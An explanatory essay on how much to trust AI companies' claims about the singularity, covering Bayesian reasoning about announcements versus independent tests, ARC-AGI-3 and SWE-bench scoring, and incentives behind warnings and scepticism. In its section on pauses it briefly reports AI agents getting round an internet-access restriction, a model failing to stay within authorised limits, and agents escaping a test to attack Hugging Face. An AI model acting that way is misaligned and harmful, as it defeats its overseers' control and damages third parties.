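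The source of a claim matters when the only evidence for it is somebody's word. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. It doesn't matter that Anthropic benefits from the news, because any mathematician can check the counterexample. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London called it "a big day" after people had checked it. But Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research, and outsiders have little besides its word for that.

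### How much a company's word is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has built an AI system that can run research projects without human help. The company then announces that it has. It would make this announcement with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.6 if it were false, because it would please investors.

Suppose that 20 of 100 companies in this position have succeeded, and 18 of those announce it. The other 80 have failed, but 48 of them announce success anyway. So 18 of the 66 announcements are true, and a listener who hears one should now think there is a 27 per cent chance that the company has succeeded.

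Suppose that outsiders test the system instead. A system that can run research projects passes with probability 0.8, and one that can't passes with probability 0.1. Sixteen of the 20 successful companies pass, and so do 8 of the other 80. Since 16 of the 24 passes are genuine, a pass raises the probability that a company has succeeded from the same 20 per cent to 67 per cent.

What counts is the ratio between the two probabilities:

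odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

The ratio is only 1.5 for the announcement but 8 for the test. The table adds other cases, all starting from 20 per cent.

| What the listener learns | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The same company says nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
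| A company that always announces success does so | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| A company that boasts mainly when it is in trouble announces success | 0.6 | 0.9 | 14% |
| The system passes an independent test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. If a listener learns that a speaker would make a claim whether or not it was true, the listener's belief should return to its starting point of 20 per cent, not drop to zero. It should fall below the starting point only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false.

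Many announcements together can provide little more evidence than one. If five companies decided independently what to say, their announcements would raise a listener's probability from 20 per cent to about 65 per cent. But AI companies compete for the same investors, and if four of them would have copied the first whether or not the claim was true, the probability should rise only to 27 per cent, as it would after one announcement.

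### Is this the singularity?

Altman's remark in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity was one of several such statements by AI executives that year. LaPresse (2026) reports that Elon Musk said on a podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity", as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (The Star, 2026) reports that at Davos that month he forecast AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, more cautiously placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Musk repeated his claim in July, in the same week as Altman's remark.

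Whether Altman was exaggerating depends on what he meant. In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that this was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without people. If the singularity is a gradual change that has already begun, he may be right, but few people would find that startling. The remark attracts attention because of Good's meaning, in which machines design their own successors. The evidence supports only the gradual meaning. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still choose the research goals and check the results.

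The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman himself believed the stronger claim. According to Shivam, Altman had said a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, but only by March 2028.

Gary Marcus made the most detailed reply, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that none of the executives had defined the word. He also points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people, but this is weak evidence, since a company can misjudge its staffing whatever AI can do. He and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage wrote a list of ten things that AGI should be able to do, and Marcus counted at most two that current systems could manage. He did the scoring himself, but the items are specific enough for other people to check, such as writing a screenplay good enough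 for an Oscar or mastering a new video game within hours. Marcus also avoids claiming too much, since he accepts that superintelligence may arrive one day, though most likely not this decade.

Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon notices nothing, because "everything still seems the same as before" (quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). If he is right, Altman's sense that the singularity has arrived is not evidence that it has, because people could not feel the difference. Bostrom instead judges by what the systems can do. He sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but says that today's AI does not keep learning, so working with it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

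Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of the singularity "made up". According to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026), he suggested that people often speculate about it to seem intellectually superior. That may be true of some of them, but it would not make them wrong. Huang's own claims need the same scrutiny. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that in September Huang said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Nvidia chips. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that standard in September. Huang plainly had a financial incentive to declare AGI, a possibility Marcus raised.

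Musk's Davos forecast is more useful than his statements about the singularity because it can turn out false by a fixed date, but the fact that he made it is very little evidence that it is true. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) reports that he predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026, and that every year from 2019 to 2025 he promised a fully self-driving Tesla by the end of the year. Electrek, a trade site with strong opinions about Tesla, calls his latest claims a desperate attempt to attach a company with falling car sales to the AI boom. It seems fairer to ignore these claims than to count them as slight evidence against what he says, because he made similar ones when Tesla was doing well.

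### One model with two scores

Exaggeration also affects measurements that outsiders make. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it.

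In ARC Prize's standard test set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in this set-up, for $26,000. The other set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 per cent in that one, for $19,000.

The higher score spread widely alongside the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second set-up even with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. The software around the model therefore made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning.

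Both scores are genuine. Someone comparing Astra with other companies' models should use 62.7 per cent, while 99.9 per cent better reflects what a developer can get from Astra with the extra software. The exaggeration came from comparing a score from one set-up with a score from the other. On the standard test, the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is still eightfold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official test understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. If the same factor of three applies to the 7.8 per cent, the fair comparison in the second set-up is 99.9 per cent against about 23 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious motive for complaining about the test, but ARC Prize's own results suggest that the complaint had some merit.

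At the launch, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Kamradt's claim is limited to the benchmark, and learning small games is a small part of what people can do.

Companies can also mislead by choosing which independent results to publicise. Suppose that outsiders run five separate tests like the one in the earlier example, and the company publishes a result only if its system passes. A system without the ability would pass at least one of the five 41 per cent of the time. A published pass should therefore raise belief that the system has the ability from 20 per cent to only 38 per cent, rather than 67 per cent. ARC Prize avoided this problem by publishing both scores itself.

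### Programming tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real faults from open-source software. Developers quoted its scores for years as evidence that AI was learning to program. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. It discarded about two thirds of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the automatic tests could reject a correct repair. It then published a cleaner set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified.

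The cleaner set also had serious faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed in September.

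Bad tests make models look weaker than they are. Because of them, even a perfect programmer who had never seen the problems might score only about 84 per cent. Leaked problems make models look stronger, because a model can reproduce a repair from its training data instead of working it out. Scores could therefore rise because models program better or because they reproduce more leaked repairs.

OpenAI had used SWE-bench scores to promote its models, so its admission about leaked problems went against its interests and deserves more trust than a boast would. Its figure for faulty tests is less complete, because its audit concentrated on problems that models failed, where faults are most likely to have lowered their scores. The audit would mostly have missed tests that were too easy to pass.

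### The comparison with religion

Some scholars think that belief in the singularity resembles religious belief. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray compares Kurzweil with Victorian spiritualists and with Bolshevik thinkers who hoped that science would defeat death. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow a pattern found in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He says they are dissatisfied with bodily life and hope that minds will soon leave their bodies behind and live in a perfected world. He adds that such promises bring prestige and money to robotics research.

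The resemblance is real in Kurzweil's case. He has spoken of re-creating his dead father with AI, and has taken large numbers of supplements to live long enough to benefit from later technology. But neither Good's argument nor Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes a promise of eternal life, so the comparison applies mainly to transcendence.

If forecasters were hoping that AI would save them, they should tend to predict human-level AI just before the end of their own lives. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found no such tendency. But more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI roughly fifteen to twenty-five years away. This suggests a different bias, perhaps towards dates close enough to be interesting but too distant to embarrass the forecaster soon.

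Yudkowsky replies to such arguments that flying-saucer cults would exist whether or not aliens did, so the cults are no evidence about aliens. Likewise, some people would hope for salvation by machine whether or not superintelligence was coming. Another common reply is that many people who expect superintelligence, including Yudkowsky, think it will be a disaster, so their belief is hardly wishful thinking. This reply is weaker than it sounds, since apocalyptic religions also predict disasters.

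*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a 2012 paper by Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors, makes a more careful charge. It argues that the arguments for the singularity are inadequate, and that believers are therefore fideists, people who believe on faith without adequate reasons. It explicitly does not conclude that the singularity will never happen, so it avoids the genetic fallacy. But the charge depends entirely on how good the arguments are. It applies to someone who took the belief from a film or a podcast, but it is harder to make against Chalmers, who set out his premises, listed what could defeat them and was far from certain of the conclusion.

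### Whether warnings are advertising

People who predict disaster may be promoting AI too. Prospect magazine argues that enthusiasts and doomsayers are less different than they seem, because both "proclaim the technology's awesome power". An opinion piece on ITWeb says that the AI industry first sought money to create abundance and now cites AI's dangers as another reason to ask for more. Huang made a similar accusation in September, when he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and said that those who warn of it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). He suspected that AI companies wanted relief from existing laws.

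Warnings take little effort to make, and some have brought valuable publicity. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and released it nine months later. OpenAI lost little by waiting, since it had no product to sell at the time. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its model Mythos because of the danger to cybersecurity. By June it had made an equally powerful model available to some customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

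But people who sell AI also complain about the warnings. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) quotes Huang as saying in January that constant pessimism was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. Altman called some rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. A warning could still help the company that gives it while hurting the rest of the industry.

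Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the end of the month. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got round a restriction on internet access. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

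These decisions were probably expensive. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, roughly what Anthropic now spends, wastes about $150 million if a tenth of that compute sits idle for two weeks. It loses less if it can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, but releasing a model late also delays its sales. A company that issued warnings only as advertising would have little reason to accept these costs.

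Some individuals have also made sacrifices. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left before his equity vested. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought their agents were hard to control, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own investigation found about 17,600 separate actions by the attacker, which makes it hard to believe the people who, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), called the attack a marketing stunt. The attack would have given OpenAI legal and commercial reasons to pause even if nobody there expected superintelligence.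 Coxon's resignation is evidence that he is sincere, but it adds little to his arguments, because people who give up money for a belief can still be mistaken.

### What sceptics stand to gain

Sceptics have incentives too, and Huang's are the largest. Nvidia's revenue was $96 billion in one quarter this year, and its customers would buy fewer chips if governments slowed AI down. In August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by September he put the danger at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). His claims that AGI has arrived and that it is harmless both help to sell chips.

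Marcus has far less money at stake, but he has spent years arguing that deep learning is inadequate and would find it awkward to admit that he was wrong. He would probably have written an article denying the singularity in July 2026 under most circumstances. The article's existence is therefore weak evidence, and readers should judge it by its arguments. News sites attract readers by mocking executives as well as by quoting them. Academics who study present harms may also have reasons to emphasise them.

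Interest rates are a useful check on claims about AI and growth, because bond traders lose money when they are wrong. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each percentage point of extra economic growth should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) by about one point. If investors believed the AI executives who talk of growth of 5 or 10 per cent or more, real rates should be near 10 per cent. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of that to spending on AI. A study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases, as if investors had expected more.

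Bond prices are evidence that investors do not expect explosive economic growth soon. They are weaker evidence that it will not happen, because investors could be wrong, and even experts who studied AI closely have repeatedly underestimated it. A superintelligence might also exist for some years before it had much effect on growth.

### The evidence that remains

A good deal of evidence remains even if a reader gives no weight to what executives such as Altman and Musk say about the singularity, to companies' measurements of their own research, or to the number of people who are excited. Mathematicians have checked the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 per cent comes from a test that ARC Prize runs in the same way for every company. METR's time horizons are also outside measurements, although METR depends on the companies for early access to models. This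 evidence supports premise 2, that more compute with better software yields more capability.

Premise 4 loses much more support, because most of the evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from companies that are raising money. Axios reports that investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI. Their investment shows that they think success is possible, but it does not show that the feedback is strong enough. Good's and Chalmers's arguments are unaffected, since both wrote before any of these products existed. Hardly any measurements support transcendence, so discounting promises leaves only the philosophical arguments for it.

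Companies could make their claims more credible by letting outsiders check them. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to examine safety. If evaluators could also measure how much of the research AI systems do without help, and publish the result even if the company disliked it, investors and critics would no longer have to guess how far to trust Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent.
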